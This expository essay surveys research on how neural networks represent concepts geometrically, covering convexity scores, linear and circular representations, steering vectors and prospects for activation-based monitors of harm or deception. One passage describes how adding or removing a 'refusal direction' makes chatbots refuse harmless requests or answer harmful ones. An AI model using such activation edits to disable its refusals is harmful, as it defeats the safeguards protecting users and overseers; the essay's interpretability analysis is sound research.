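Gärdenfors argued that convex concepts are easier to learn. Tětková and colleagues tested a version of this by asking whether the classes that were most convex before fine-tuning were the ones the model recognised best afterwards. They measured recognition by *recall*, the share of a class's examples that the model labels correctly.

In the preprint, both convexity scores correlated weakly with later recall, at 0.22 ± 0.06 for the graph score and 0.24 ± 0.06 for the Euclidean score. A straight line fitted to either score would therefore account for about 5 or 6% of the variation in recall (the square of the correlation).

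The *Supplementary Materials* give a similar figure for the graph score alone, a correlation of 0.265 across the 1,000 classes of photographs. They also report how much of the variation in recall a straight line explains for each kind of data: 7% for photographs, 12% for text, 18% for blood cells, 69% for movement and less than 1% for speech. The movement figure is based on only four classes. The fine-tuned speech model recognised nearly every digit, which left almost no variation to explain. With all five kinds of data pooled, the line explained 27%, but some of that may come from differences between the datasets, because the scores aren't comparable across them.

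*Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), a news article from the university, quotes Lars Kai Hansen, who led the study, as suggesting that convexity "might be a useful indicator of a model's potential". The correlations don't test this, because they compare classes within a model, and judging a model's potential would require a comparison across many models. They also don't show that convexity helps a model learn. Zebras look unlike most other animals, so a model might give them a fairly convex region early on and recognise them easily later, without either causing the other. Testing whether convexity helps would require making some classes more convex during training and checking whether the model then learned them better.

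### Regions that are convex by construction

At the last layer, the Euclidean score is always 100%, because each class's region there is an intersection of half-spaces. Tětková and colleagues prove this for networks that end in softmax, which turns the linear scores into probabilities without changing which class ranks highest. The result doesn't depend on training, so a network with random weights would also score 100%.

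The theorem also affects how we should interpret scores in the layers just before the last one. If the remaining layers together are close to an affine map, the regions there will also be close to convex, because the set of points that an affine map sends into a convex set is convex. A Euclidean score that rises towards 100% near the end of a network is therefore partly a consequence of the final linear step. High scores in the early and middle layers are more informative, because much nonlinear computation is still to come.

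The theorem doesn't cover regions defined by human labels. A follow-up on speech models, *Convexity-based Pruning of Speech Representation Models* (2024), computed the graph score from the true labels instead. Human labels are usually the ones that matter for monitoring, because a company wants to detect harmful requests, not just requests the model would classify as harmful.

### Is there any such measurement for harm or deception?

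Apparently no one has published a measurement of either score for harmful requests or deception in a large language model. The language model in the Danish study, RoBERTa, is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. It was trained to fill in missing words and isn't a chatbot. The classes were discussion topics, which a classifier can often recognise from vocabulary alone. Whether a request is harmful can depend on who is asking and why, and an honest answer can use the same words as a deceptive one. It would be a stretch to assume that the result for topics carries over to harmful requests or deception.

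Janiak and colleagues moved in a straight line from one prompt's activation to another's and measured how the model's output changed. This resembles the Euclidean score, but without class labels. They tested chatbot-style architectures of up to 7 billion parameters, using hand-written examples and 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages sampled from English books. In untrained models, the output changed at a nearly steady rate along the line. With more training, and in larger models, the change became increasingly concentrated in a sharp jump.

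For pairs of very different prompts, the line between their activations seemed to cross only one boundary. Convex regions would produce this result, because a straight line that leaves a convex set never re-enters it. But a line between two regions is a weak test of convexity. The regions also group activations by the next word they lead to, so a "harmful" region might consist of many of these smaller regions.

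*A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* (Zhao, 2026) applied a version of the graph score to four models that turn sentences into points. The classes were seven states of mind that Zhao defined, from "Collapse" to "Unity", each with its own set of short sentences. Average scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. These scores are probably inflated, because the definition appears to count the two ends of each route, which are chosen from the class. A route with one point in between would then score at least two thirds, even if that point belonged to another class. For these figures, Zhao also linked each sentence to 30 neighbours, which makes routes short.

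Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) studied harm in *Beyond Red-Teaming* but didn't score convexity. They trained three classifiers to detect harmful text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They then fitted a box around the last-layer activations of 9,900 toxic texts, choosing its axes to make it as tight as possible. If toxic texts fill a convex region, one might expect new toxic texts to fall inside the box. Of 100 new ones, 83% did for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama, and the researchers concluded that Llama's harmful activations resist "convex enclosure".

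I don't think this follows. Llama's own classifier ends with a linear score and a threshold, so the region it labels harmful is a half-space, which is convex. With a threshold chosen on the same test texts, that half-space contained all 100 of the new toxic texts and only 3 of 100 harmless ones, though it missed some of the toxic texts used to build the box. So there is a convex region that catches harmful text well, and the box was a poor estimate of it.

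### Two traps in high dimensions

The box did badly mainly because it has so many sides. Suppose, to simplify, that the coordinates of an activation are independent of each other. If we rank a new text and the 9,900 old ones on a single coordinate, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 9,901 places. The chance that it comes first or last, and so falls outside the box on that coordinate, is 2/9,901. To be inside the box, it has to avoid this on all K coordinates, and the chance of that is

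(1 − 2/9,901)^K.

For the smallest GPT-2, with 768 coordinates, the simple formula gives 86%, close to the 83% the researchers found. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 coordinates, it gives 44%, while the measured figure is 23%. The formula leaves out a further effect of dimension. The researchers fitted the axes to the 9,900 texts, and with thousands of axes to adjust, some of the fit will reflect accidents of the sample. Kezins and colleagues list high dimension as a limitation of their boxes.

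A convex hull is even tighter than a box because it lies inside every box around the same points. In 2021 Randall Balestriero and colleagues argued that in high dimensions new data almost always fall outside the convex hull of the training data. This can happen even when the true region is convex, as with a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions.

If we pick points evenly from the ball, the chance that a point lies within 0.9 of the centre is 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000. So nearly every new point is close to the surface. A slice through such a point, at right angles to the line from the centre, cuts off a cap with less than (1 − 0.9²)^50 of the ball's volume, or about 10^(−36). Even a trillion training points would almost certainly all miss the cap. Their convex hull then lies entirely on the other side of the slice, so the new point is outside it.

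A low capture rate is therefore no evidence that a concept isn't convex. The problem also limits what a high Euclidean score can show. The score only tests points between pairs of known activations, and these all lie inside the convex hull of the known activations. If new inputs nearly always land outside that hull, even a perfect score doesn't show how the network will treat them. The problem depends on how many directions the activations actually vary in, so it is milder if that number is far smaller than the layer's dimension.

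The opposite mistake is to be impressed when a hyperplane separates a small number of points. Take K + 1 points in K dimensions that don't all lie on one hyperplane, and label each of them +1 or −1 in any way you like. To separate the labels, it is enough to find w and b such that

w·x + b = the label of x

for every point x. That is K + 1 equations in K + 1 unknowns (the K entries of w, plus b), and they always have a solution if the points don't share a hyperplane. The coin-toss limit of about 2K points is higher, but it concerns what will almost certainly happen with random labels. Up to K + 1 points, separation is guaranteed for every possible labelling.

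The photograph dataset had 50 test images per class, and each of the model's activations had 768 numbers. Barring special alignments, a hyperplane can separate the images of any seven classes from those of any eight others, 750 images in all, even if the labels are shuffled, so finding one is uninformative. Checking whether the convex hull of a class contains images from other classes would be just as uninformative, because the hull of any 50 images, whatever their classes, would almost certainly contain none of the rest.

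Both Danish scores avoid this mistake. The Euclidean score depends on how the network classifies points between the data, and the researchers compared the graph score with a random-label baseline. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) avoids it by measuring classification capacity, which is how well the geometry of the activations supports classification, rather than testing whether a hyperplane can separate a few examples.

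### Are the convex regions similar to human concepts?

Even if a model's classes are convex, they might not be arranged as human concepts are. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024) compares the graph score with human judgements of similarity. The judgements come from a dataset in which people saw three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out, more than 4.7 million times in total. A model's odd one out is the picture left after pairing the two with the most similar activations. Random guessing would match the human answer a third of the time, and people agree with each other 67% of the time. The researchers measured convexity on 27 broad categories that people had defined, such as animals or vehicles, with 100 pictures in each.

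The study tested three families of image model, each in two sizes, before and after fine-tuning. Across layers in the first half of the models, convexity and agreement with people had a correlation of 0.91. Both quantities rise with depth there, so they would be correlated even if they were otherwise unrelated. In the second half, the correlation was 0.4 before fine-tuning and −0.54 after.

Comparing models before and after fine-tuning gives better evidence than correlations across layers. Fine-tuning raised the graph score at the last layer by 27 percentage points on average, but agreement with people barely changed, rising in some models and falling in others. In the large version of the BEiT model, the graph score rose from 20% to 72% while agreement fell from 37.0% to 36.3%. Training a model to sort pictures into categories evidently makes the categories more compact without bringing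 the similarities it represents closer to human judgments.

The researchers also tried the reverse, transforming the activations with an affine map chosen to make the distances between pictures match human judgements better. For the last layer before fine-tuning, agreement with people rose by 14 points on average and the graph score by 3. After fine-tuning, the same procedure raised agreement by about as much but lowered the graph score by 2.5 points on average.

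This experiment also exposes a weakness of the graph score. An invertible affine map can't change whether a region is convex in the ordinary sense, but the graph score moved by as much as 8 points because stretching the space changes which points are neighbours. Tětková and colleagues prove only that the score is unchanged by maps that preserve distances, such as rotations, and by maps that scale every direction equally. The score therefore depends on how much weight each direction gets, and it isn't obvious that distances in a network's activation space weight the directions correctly.

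### Extracting conceptual spaces from language models

Gärdenfors's theory is about spaces with meaningful dimensions, such as sweetness or hue, but the raw coordinates of an activation usually aren't meaningful. One could first look for such dimensions, then test for convex regions. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert, 2025) makes progress on the first step.

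To find a dimension for sweetness, they give a language model the phrase "a very sweet food" and record the activation, v. They also record an activation, h, for each food, using phrases such as "food item banana", and score the food's sweetness as the product v·h. They test the method against human ratings of 590 foods on six aspects of taste, measuring how often the scores correctly rank two foods by, for example, sweetness or bitterness.

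With an unmodified Llama model of 8 billion parameters, the method was right 53.5% of the time, barely above chance. The descriptions of typical foods lay in a different part of the space from the foods themselves. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to bring such descriptions closer to their examples, so that "a tall mountain" would be near "Mount Everest", and to rank rocks, smells and pieces of music. Accuracy on taste rose to 72.6%, although the fine-tuning used none of the taste ratings. The sweetness scores correlated at 0.75 with the human ratings, but the model made some large errors, such as rating coffee with sugar far sweeter than people did and cola less sweet.

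The gain suggests that the model already had a lot of information about taste, in a form that this method couldn't extract. But the fine-tuning changed the activation space, so the result doesn't show that the original model had a clear dimension for sweetness.

Kumar and colleagues ranked foods along dimensions but didn't test whether any category formed a convex region. Their method would make such a test much easier to interpret because it uses six dimensions instead of 4,096. In six dimensions, a hyperplane generally couldn't separate a few hundred foods that were labeled arbitrarily, so finding that "dessert" was convex would be informative. However, the method assumes that each quality, such as sweetness, corresponds to a single direction.

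## Are language-model concepts directions?

Kumar and colleagues scored every food's sweetness along a single direction in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to concepts in general. The idea became popular in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that, in the word vectors a small language model had learned, subtracting "king" from "queen" gave almost the same result as subtracting "man" from "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

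### An activation as a sum of concepts

In its most explicit form, the linear representation hypothesis is an equation for an activation h. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give it as a sum, which in simple notation is

h = b + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + ... + xₙvₙ.

Here b is a constant, vᵢ is the vector for concept i, and xᵢ measures how strongly that concept is present. The sum is *sparse*, meaning almost all the x's are zero for any one token. A passage about the Eiffel Tower, for example, rarely involves quantum physics. Researchers usually also assume that the concept vectors are nearly *orthogonal* (at right angles to each other).

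These assumptions matter because a model needs far more concepts than it has dimensions, and only K vectors can be exactly orthogonal in K dimensions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain how a model could store more concepts by letting their vectors overlap slightly, which researchers call *superposition*. However, this overlap means that when one concept is present, others look slightly present too. Suppose all the vectors have length 1 and random directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of any two typically has a size of about 1/√4096, or 1/64. If 50 concepts are present at strength 1, estimating another concept's strength as v·(h − b) will give an error of about √50/64 ≈ 0.11. With 4,096 concepts present, the error would be about 1, as large as the strength of a concept that is present.

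When vectors greatly outnumber the K dimensions, they cannot all be arbitrarily close to orthogonal, because their squared cosines must average at least about 1/K. In 100 dimensions, some pairs must therefore be nearly 6 degrees away from a right angle. This rules out an estimate, repeated by Beckmann and Queloz, that 100 dimensions could hold 100,000 vectors at angles of 88 to 92 degrees to each other. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room.

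Researchers look for the vectors by training a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used one to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The direction was active for pictures of the bridge and mentions of it in several languages. When the researchers fixed its strength at ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. But Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers still disagree about whether the directions sparse autoencoders find are the ones the model uses.

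Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the concepts a model uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Researchers have found exceptions, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. The strong version is therefore false if taken literally, but researchers still disagree about whether exceptions are rare.

### Three meanings of "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that people who call a concept linear can mean three things. They can mean that word pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" differ by the same vector. They can mean that a linear probe can read the concept from an activation. Or they can mean that adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing others, for example by switching the text from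 English to French but not changing whether it is about a man or a woman.

At a model's last step, the three are closely related. The model has an output vector u(y) for every possible next word y, and gives that word the score h·u(y), where h is the final activation. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities in such a way that the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is

h·u(queen) − h·u(king) = h·(u(queen) − u(king)).

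If every such pair differs by a positive multiple of one vector g, then h·g measures gender for all of them, so a linear probe works. Adding a vector s to h changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by s·(u(queen) − u(king)), so s steers towards "queen" whenever s·g is positive. Adding s doesn't affect the choice between an English word and its French equivalent if the dot product of s with the difference between their u vectors is zero.

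Under this argument, s and g may point in different directions. Park and colleagues addressed this by measuring angles with a "causal inner product", which makes concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, orthogonal. The probing and steering directions then coincide. They tested the theory on a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, shared directions appeared for gender, translation, plurals and capital cities, but not for the relation between a part and a whole.

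The proofs apply only to the final layer, but in experiments, probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this as an open problem. The best theoretical support for the hypothesis therefore concerns a different part of the model from much of the best experimental evidence.

### Why a direction gives a convex region

Adding a threshold to a direction gives a half-space, as with a linear probe. Everything outside a half-space is another half-space, so treating a concept as a direction with a threshold implies that both the concept and its negation are convex.

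This claim is stronger than Gärdenfors's because it requires everything outside the concept to be convex too. A disc is convex, for example, but the region around it isn't. The half-spaces resemble his examples "long" and "heavy". "Lukewarm", by contrast, covers a convex interval on a temperature scale, but the temperatures outside that interval lie in two separate pieces. A model could still represent "lukewarm" with a new direction along which lukewarm things score higher than both hot and cold ones.

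The sum of concept vectors gives exact half-spaces only if no concept vector is a linear combination of the others. In that case, each concept j has a vector w with w·vⱼ = 1 and w·vᵢ = 0 for every other concept i. Then w·(h − b) = xⱼ, so a threshold on xⱼ gives a half-space. In superposition there are more vectors than dimensions, so some concepts have no such w. For example, if three concepts in a plane have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (1, 1) could come from the third concept alone or the first two together. A linear probe can then only estimate a concept's strength, with the kind of error calculated above.

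### Categories as polytopes

"Animal" has no natural opposite as "male" does, so there are no word pairs to subtract. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to such concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They require that adding the "animal" vector to the final activation makes animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "cat". Those odds stay the same only if the vector has the same dot product with the output vectors of both words, so it must have the same dot product with the output vector of every animal word. All non-animal words must also share a single value, and a suitable choice of origin makes that value zero.

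In the exact theory, a chicken is just as much an animal as a dog. This conflicts with prototype theory, in which members of a category differ in how typical they are. Park and colleagues expect the products in real models to scatter around the predicted values rather than match them exactly.

The shared value also gives each concept vector a length, so Park and colleagues can define a shape for a category. The category {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} is the polytope with those four vectors as its corners, a tetrahedron. This shape is convex by definition, and its corners are concept vectors rather than activations, so it isn't evidence that "animal" is a convex region. In the ideal case, when words are projected into the space of the tetrahedron, all the words for one kind of animal land on the same corner, and nothing lies between the corners.

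The theory also predicts that the vector for a narrower concept, such as "mammal", should be the vector for the broader concept "animal" plus a part orthogonal to it. Park and colleagues tested the theory on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, using 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each concept's vector from some of its words and checked it on the rest. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-back nouns scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. This pattern vanished when the researchers shuffled the words' vectors.

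*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique, applies the same analysis to categories of random, unrelated objects. These also formed polytopes, as did animal categories in a model with random, untrained output vectors. This is unsurprising, since almost any four points in 2,048 dimensions are the corners of a tetrahedron. The critique also argues that orthogonality is expected in so many dimensions, especially after Park and colleagues' rescaling.

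In reply, Kiho Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and said the polytopes followed from how the team had defined concept vectors. His answer on hierarchies was better. High dimension makes unrelated vectors orthogonal, but the cosine in question would then be about −0.71 for vectors of equal length, not zero. Overlapping word lists are a more serious problem. Every mammal word is also an animal word, and this overlap produced a cosine near zero even with shuffled vectors. Park therefore split the data to remove the overlap, and the cosine stayed near zero for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones.

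That is good evidence for the prediction about hierarchies in the final layer's word vectors, but the pattern may not hold more widely. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tests the prediction on activations for mathematical concepts in two models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The theory says a concept's vector should contain its parent's vector, so subtracting the parent's vector should leave a remainder orthogonal to it, with a cosine of 0. The cosine was actually −0.67 to −0.68, close to the −0.70 found with an unrelated concept in place of the parent. This means the concept's vector was nearly orthogonal to its parent's. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces hierarchical geometry to which words tend to appear together, so the pattern may not require any special mechanism for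 hierarchies.

### Concepts as overlapping half-spaces

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) assigns directions to attributes instead of whole concepts. "Can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs" each get a direction and a threshold, which define a half-space, and "bird" is the region where these half-spaces overlap. That region is convex, but its complement generally isn't. This account is closer to Gärdenfors's view than one that gives each concept a single half-space, because only the attributes need flat boundaries.

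To test whether attributes have flat boundaries, Xiong took terms from five areas of WordNet and had GPT-4o choose the attributes and label which terms had them. Results were measured by F1, which combines the share of flagged terms that were correct with the share of correct terms that were flagged. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, flat boundaries scored 78 to 83 out of 100 for animals, plants and food, and 70 to 75 for events and cognition. Random directions scored 45 to 50. A linear probe can clearly recover information about the attributes, but Xiong didn't compare flat boundaries with curved ones. Errors would also add up if a term had to have every attribute of a concept to belong to it. If each attribute is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, all five attributes of a concept are right only 33% of the time. Xiong avoids this by using graded scores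 instead of strict membership.

In the lattice, the "or" of two concepts is the most specific concept that contains both, defined by the attributes they share. For "dog" and "wolf", the method ranked "predator" and "animal" highly. The region stays convex, but it also includes things that are neither dogs nor wolves, which an ordinary "or" would exclude. A monitor for "phishing or malware" built this way could flag anything with the attributes the two share.

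### Refusal as a cone of directions

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that seemed to control whether chatbots refuse requests. They found it by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Models refused harmless requests when this direction was added to their activations, and answered harmful ones when it was removed. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more such directions by training them. Adding more of each direction had to make refusals steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals without changing answers to harmless requests.

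The trained directions had fewer side effects. Removing the averaged direction lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on a truthfulness test from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the trained one lowered it only to 51.4, so the averaged direction evidently represented more than refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues also found whole *cones* of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions. A cone of this kind contains every sum

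λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + ... + λₙbₙ

in which the b's are orthogonal vectors and the λ's are zero or positive, but not all zero. Every direction in the cone affects refusal. Orthogonal directions can still interfere with each other, because later layers are nonlinear, so the researchers tested separately whether changing activity along one altered the effect of another. They found several refusal directions that were independent in this stricter sense.

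The cone is convex, but the region of activations that lead to refusal need not be. The cone contains the vectors that can be added to an activation to cause refusal, not the activations that result. Suppose a model refuses whenever either coordinate of an activation is above 1. Adding enough of (1, 0), (0, 1) or any positive mixture of them leads to refusal, so the steering directions form a convex cone. But the refusal region is L-shaped. It isn't convex, because it contains (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) but not their midpoint, (0.75, 0.75).

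### Evidence for directions

Some of the most direct evidence comes from comparing models with people. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) uses a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. To find a direction for each of 32 scales, the researchers subtracted the activations within each of ten pairs of opposites and averaged the differences. They then measured where the 360 words fell along that direction. In Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters, these positions correlated with the human ratings on every scale, and the correlations ranged from just above 0.3 to over 0.8. The measurements came from the lower and middle layers, so the final-layer proofs don't explain them.

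The same study gives evidence against the assumption that concept vectors are nearly orthogonal. If the 32 directions were orthogonal, the three most important dimensions would account for 9% of the variation among them. They accounted for more than 45% in the small model and more than 33% in the large one. The overlap also affected the model's behaviour. For example, moving the word "piano" towards "beautiful" could make the model more likely to call it soft. Across pairs of scales, the size of this side effect correlated with the cosine between the two directions. People's ratings of beauty and softness are related too, so the overlap may be useful to the model.

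The 2026 survey *Beyond the Black Box* reports similar evidence for more abstract concepts. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a direction that separated true statements from false ones across several topics. Other researchers trained probes on checkpoints of a model and found that concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early in training.

The accuracy of linear probes can depend heavily on which concept researchers choose to look for. Lee and colleagues recount that a model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello seemed at first to represent the board nonlinearly, because linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time. When Neel Nanda and colleagues instead probed for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A piece is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "theirs" on white's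 turn. No flat boundary can generally separate the cases that meet either condition from those that meet neither, even if "mine" and "black's turn" are both directions.

Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a linear map could take a model from a country to its capital, but not from a company to its chief executive. Linear maps tended to work for pairs that often appeared together in the training data. This suggests that directions may be less reliable for rare concepts, although the link is only a correlation.

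### Why steering sometimes fails

If a behaviour is a direction, adding the direction should reliably produce the behaviour. But a steering vector that works on average often has no effect, or the opposite effect, on a particular prompt. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied why, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. Each steering vector was the average difference between the model's activations for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that did not.

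Steering tended to be more reliable when the differences between paired answers pointed in similar directions before averaging, and when the two kinds of answer separated well along the steering vector. Both results make sense if a behaviour is one direction, because every pair of answers should then differ along it. If the differences point in many directions, their average may describe none of them well.

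Braun concludes that the unreliable behaviours have nonlinear representations that one vector can't approximate. That is plausible, but these measurements can't rule out other explanations, such as a set of questions that mixes several behaviours, each with its own direction. Braun also found that seven wordings of the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. This is hard to reconcile with a single direction per behaviour, though it would be consistent with a cone.

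Defenders of the hypothesis accept that it has exceptions. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) holds that not all representations are perfectly linear, but that many high-level ones are close enough for practical use. The average success of steering supports this. That average doesn't show whether a particular vector will work, but someone who relies on one can check it first with Braun's measurements. Failed steering also doesn't show that a monitor would fail, because a direction can be good for detecting a concept but poor for steering the model.

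### Can the hypothesis be proved wrong?

Lee and colleagues question whether the linear representation hypothesis is really a hypothesis. The strong version is testable, but the exceptions refute it. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those concepts. Results also depend heavily on the test. GloVe, a set of word vectors, scored 75% on an early collection of analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to what?" but less than 30% on a larger and more varied one.

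Their solution is to limit each claim to one model, one layer, one concept and one distribution of inputs. A concept is linearly represented at that layer if some linear probe has an average error below a stated tolerance on inputs from that distribution. Because the error is averaged over the whole distribution, separating a small sample isn't enough. Whether the model *uses* the information is a separate claim, because a probe could read a concept perfectly from activations even if the rest of the model didn't use it. Testing that claim requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

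Claims of this kind can be wrong, but each covers so little that someone who has tested deception in one model would have to start again with the next. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a theorem that helps somewhat. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models that give the same probabilities to every text or in none of them. Real models never match that closely, so it is unclear how far the theorem applies to them. Beckmann and Queloz write that superposition, the idea that a model can have more concept directions than dimensions, may turn out to be false but is a useful working hypothesis, as the caloric theory of heat once was. Its usefulness is a reason to keep looking for directions, but not to assume that a given concept has one.

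### One hypothesis or several?

Yao and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims rather than a single testable one, and that these claims differ in when they count two sets of activations as the same representation. Suppose two concepts in a plane have the steering vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best probe for the first concept is also (1, 0), since it ignores the second. If every activation (x, y) is rewritten as (x + y, y), no information is lost, and if the next step multiplies by a matrix, a different matrix can cancel the change exactly. The steering vector for the first concept is still (1, 0), but its probe is now (1, −1), and the steering vector for the second concept is (1, 1). The two steering vectors, which were at right angles, are now 45 degrees apart, and the first concept's probe no longer matches its steering vector.

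This kind of coordinate change is an affine map, so it preserves half-spaces and convex regions but can change angles. The claim that a concept has a flat boundary is therefore more robust than the claim that concept vectors are nearly orthogonal. Yao and colleagues also point out that researchers can switch between claims without noticing. Arditi's team added their refusal vector at full length in one experiment, so its length mattered. In another, they removed the component along the vector's line, so only the line mattered. Both experiments worked, but they support slightly different claims about a "refusal direction".

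One answer is Park and colleagues' causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that makes probes and steering vectors agree. But they acknowledge that many inner products would meet their condition and that they have no principle for choosing among them. Angles may also be more meaningful in some parts of a model than in others. Inside an attention module, the model multiplies two sets of vectors, queries and keys, to compare them. We can stretch the queries in any way and adjust the keys to compensate without changing the output, so we can learn nothing about what the model computes from the angles between queries. This particular freedom doesn't affect the residual stream, which is where most research on directions is done.

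The choice of claim also determines what counts as a counterexample. The circle of weekdays refutes the strong version if each concept has to be a single direction, but not if a concept can be a flat subspace with several dimensions, because the circle lies in a plane. But that plane also contains the circle's centre, which doesn't correspond to any day.

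## When do concepts lie on curved surfaces?

The circle formed by the days of the week is the best-known curve in a language model, and a simplified version shows how a curve affects a linear probe. In this version, the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and ending with Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). A probe for the weekend can use the direction w = (0.22, −0.97), which points halfway between Saturday and Sunday.

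| Days | Days from the middle of the weekend | Score w·h |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, Sunday | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Friday, Monday | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| Thursday, Tuesday | 2.5 | −0.62 |
| Wednesday | 3.5 | −1.00 |

A threshold of 0.56 picks out Saturday and Sunday, and a line can separate any other run of consecutive days from the rest. But no line can separate Monday and Thursday from the other days, because the segment between them crosses the segment between Tuesday and Friday, and the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line. Of the 126 ways to choose some but not all of the days, only 42 are consecutive runs.

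The circle isn't convex, because the straight segment from Monday to Thursday leaves the circle and passes within 0.22 of its centre. A route through neighbouring points, like those used in the graph score, would follow the arc through Tuesday and Wednesday.

We can also give each day a small extra coordinate of its own, so that Monday has 0.1 in the first extra position and 0 in the other six, Tuesday has 0.1 in the second, and so on. A probe that ignores the circle and adds the extra coordinates for Monday and Thursday gives those two days a score of 0.1 and every other day 0. The same method separates all 126 sets. But the widest empty strip between those two days and the other five is only about 0.085 wide, compared with 0.68 for the weekend, so about an eighth as much noise would be enough to cause mistakes.

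### Circles in three language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that no choice of axes could split into simpler ones. By their definition, a feature splits if its parts are statistically independent or never occur together. A circle doesn't split, because each coordinate limits the other however the axes are rotated. On a unit circle, for example, if one coordinate is 1, the other must be 0.

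They looked for such features by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders, then rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, one group had the days of the week in order around a circle. Other groups had the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The researchers found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

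Finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", about what guessing would give, so the evidence shows only that it contains the circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B got 31 and 29 of these questions right, and they did much better on questions about months, with 125 and 143 right out of 144.

In those two models, Engels and colleagues moved the activation for the day or month named in the question to another position on the circle and set everything else in the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. This is good evidence that both models use the information in the circle.

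*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by adding numbers rather than by rotating the circle. When asked what month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The researchers showed this by moving part of an activation from one prompt to another. When they moved the part that carries the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". In the other direction, the activation from the question about August made an addition prompt produce 14, or sometimes 114. When the model got a months question wrong, this method still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of the errors came from converting the sum back into a month.

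The model uses the same adding mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. In one layer, 28 neurons do most of the adding, and switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The mechanism does use circles, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers (the circle for 2 separates odd from even). The weekday circle apparently represents the day given in the question, and the model does the arithmetic on the number circles. This fits the earlier interventions, since changing the given day should change the answer however the model adds. The details may differ in other models, because Feucht and colleagues studied only one.

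### Why a model might bend a concept

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes a general theory that treats a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the dates in a year, with distance measured in days. Its first hypothesis is that each value z corresponds to one direction φ(z), a vector of length 1, and that φ is continuous. If so, the vectors form a shape that is connected in the same way as the concept. For example, dates form a loop, and years form a curve with two ends.

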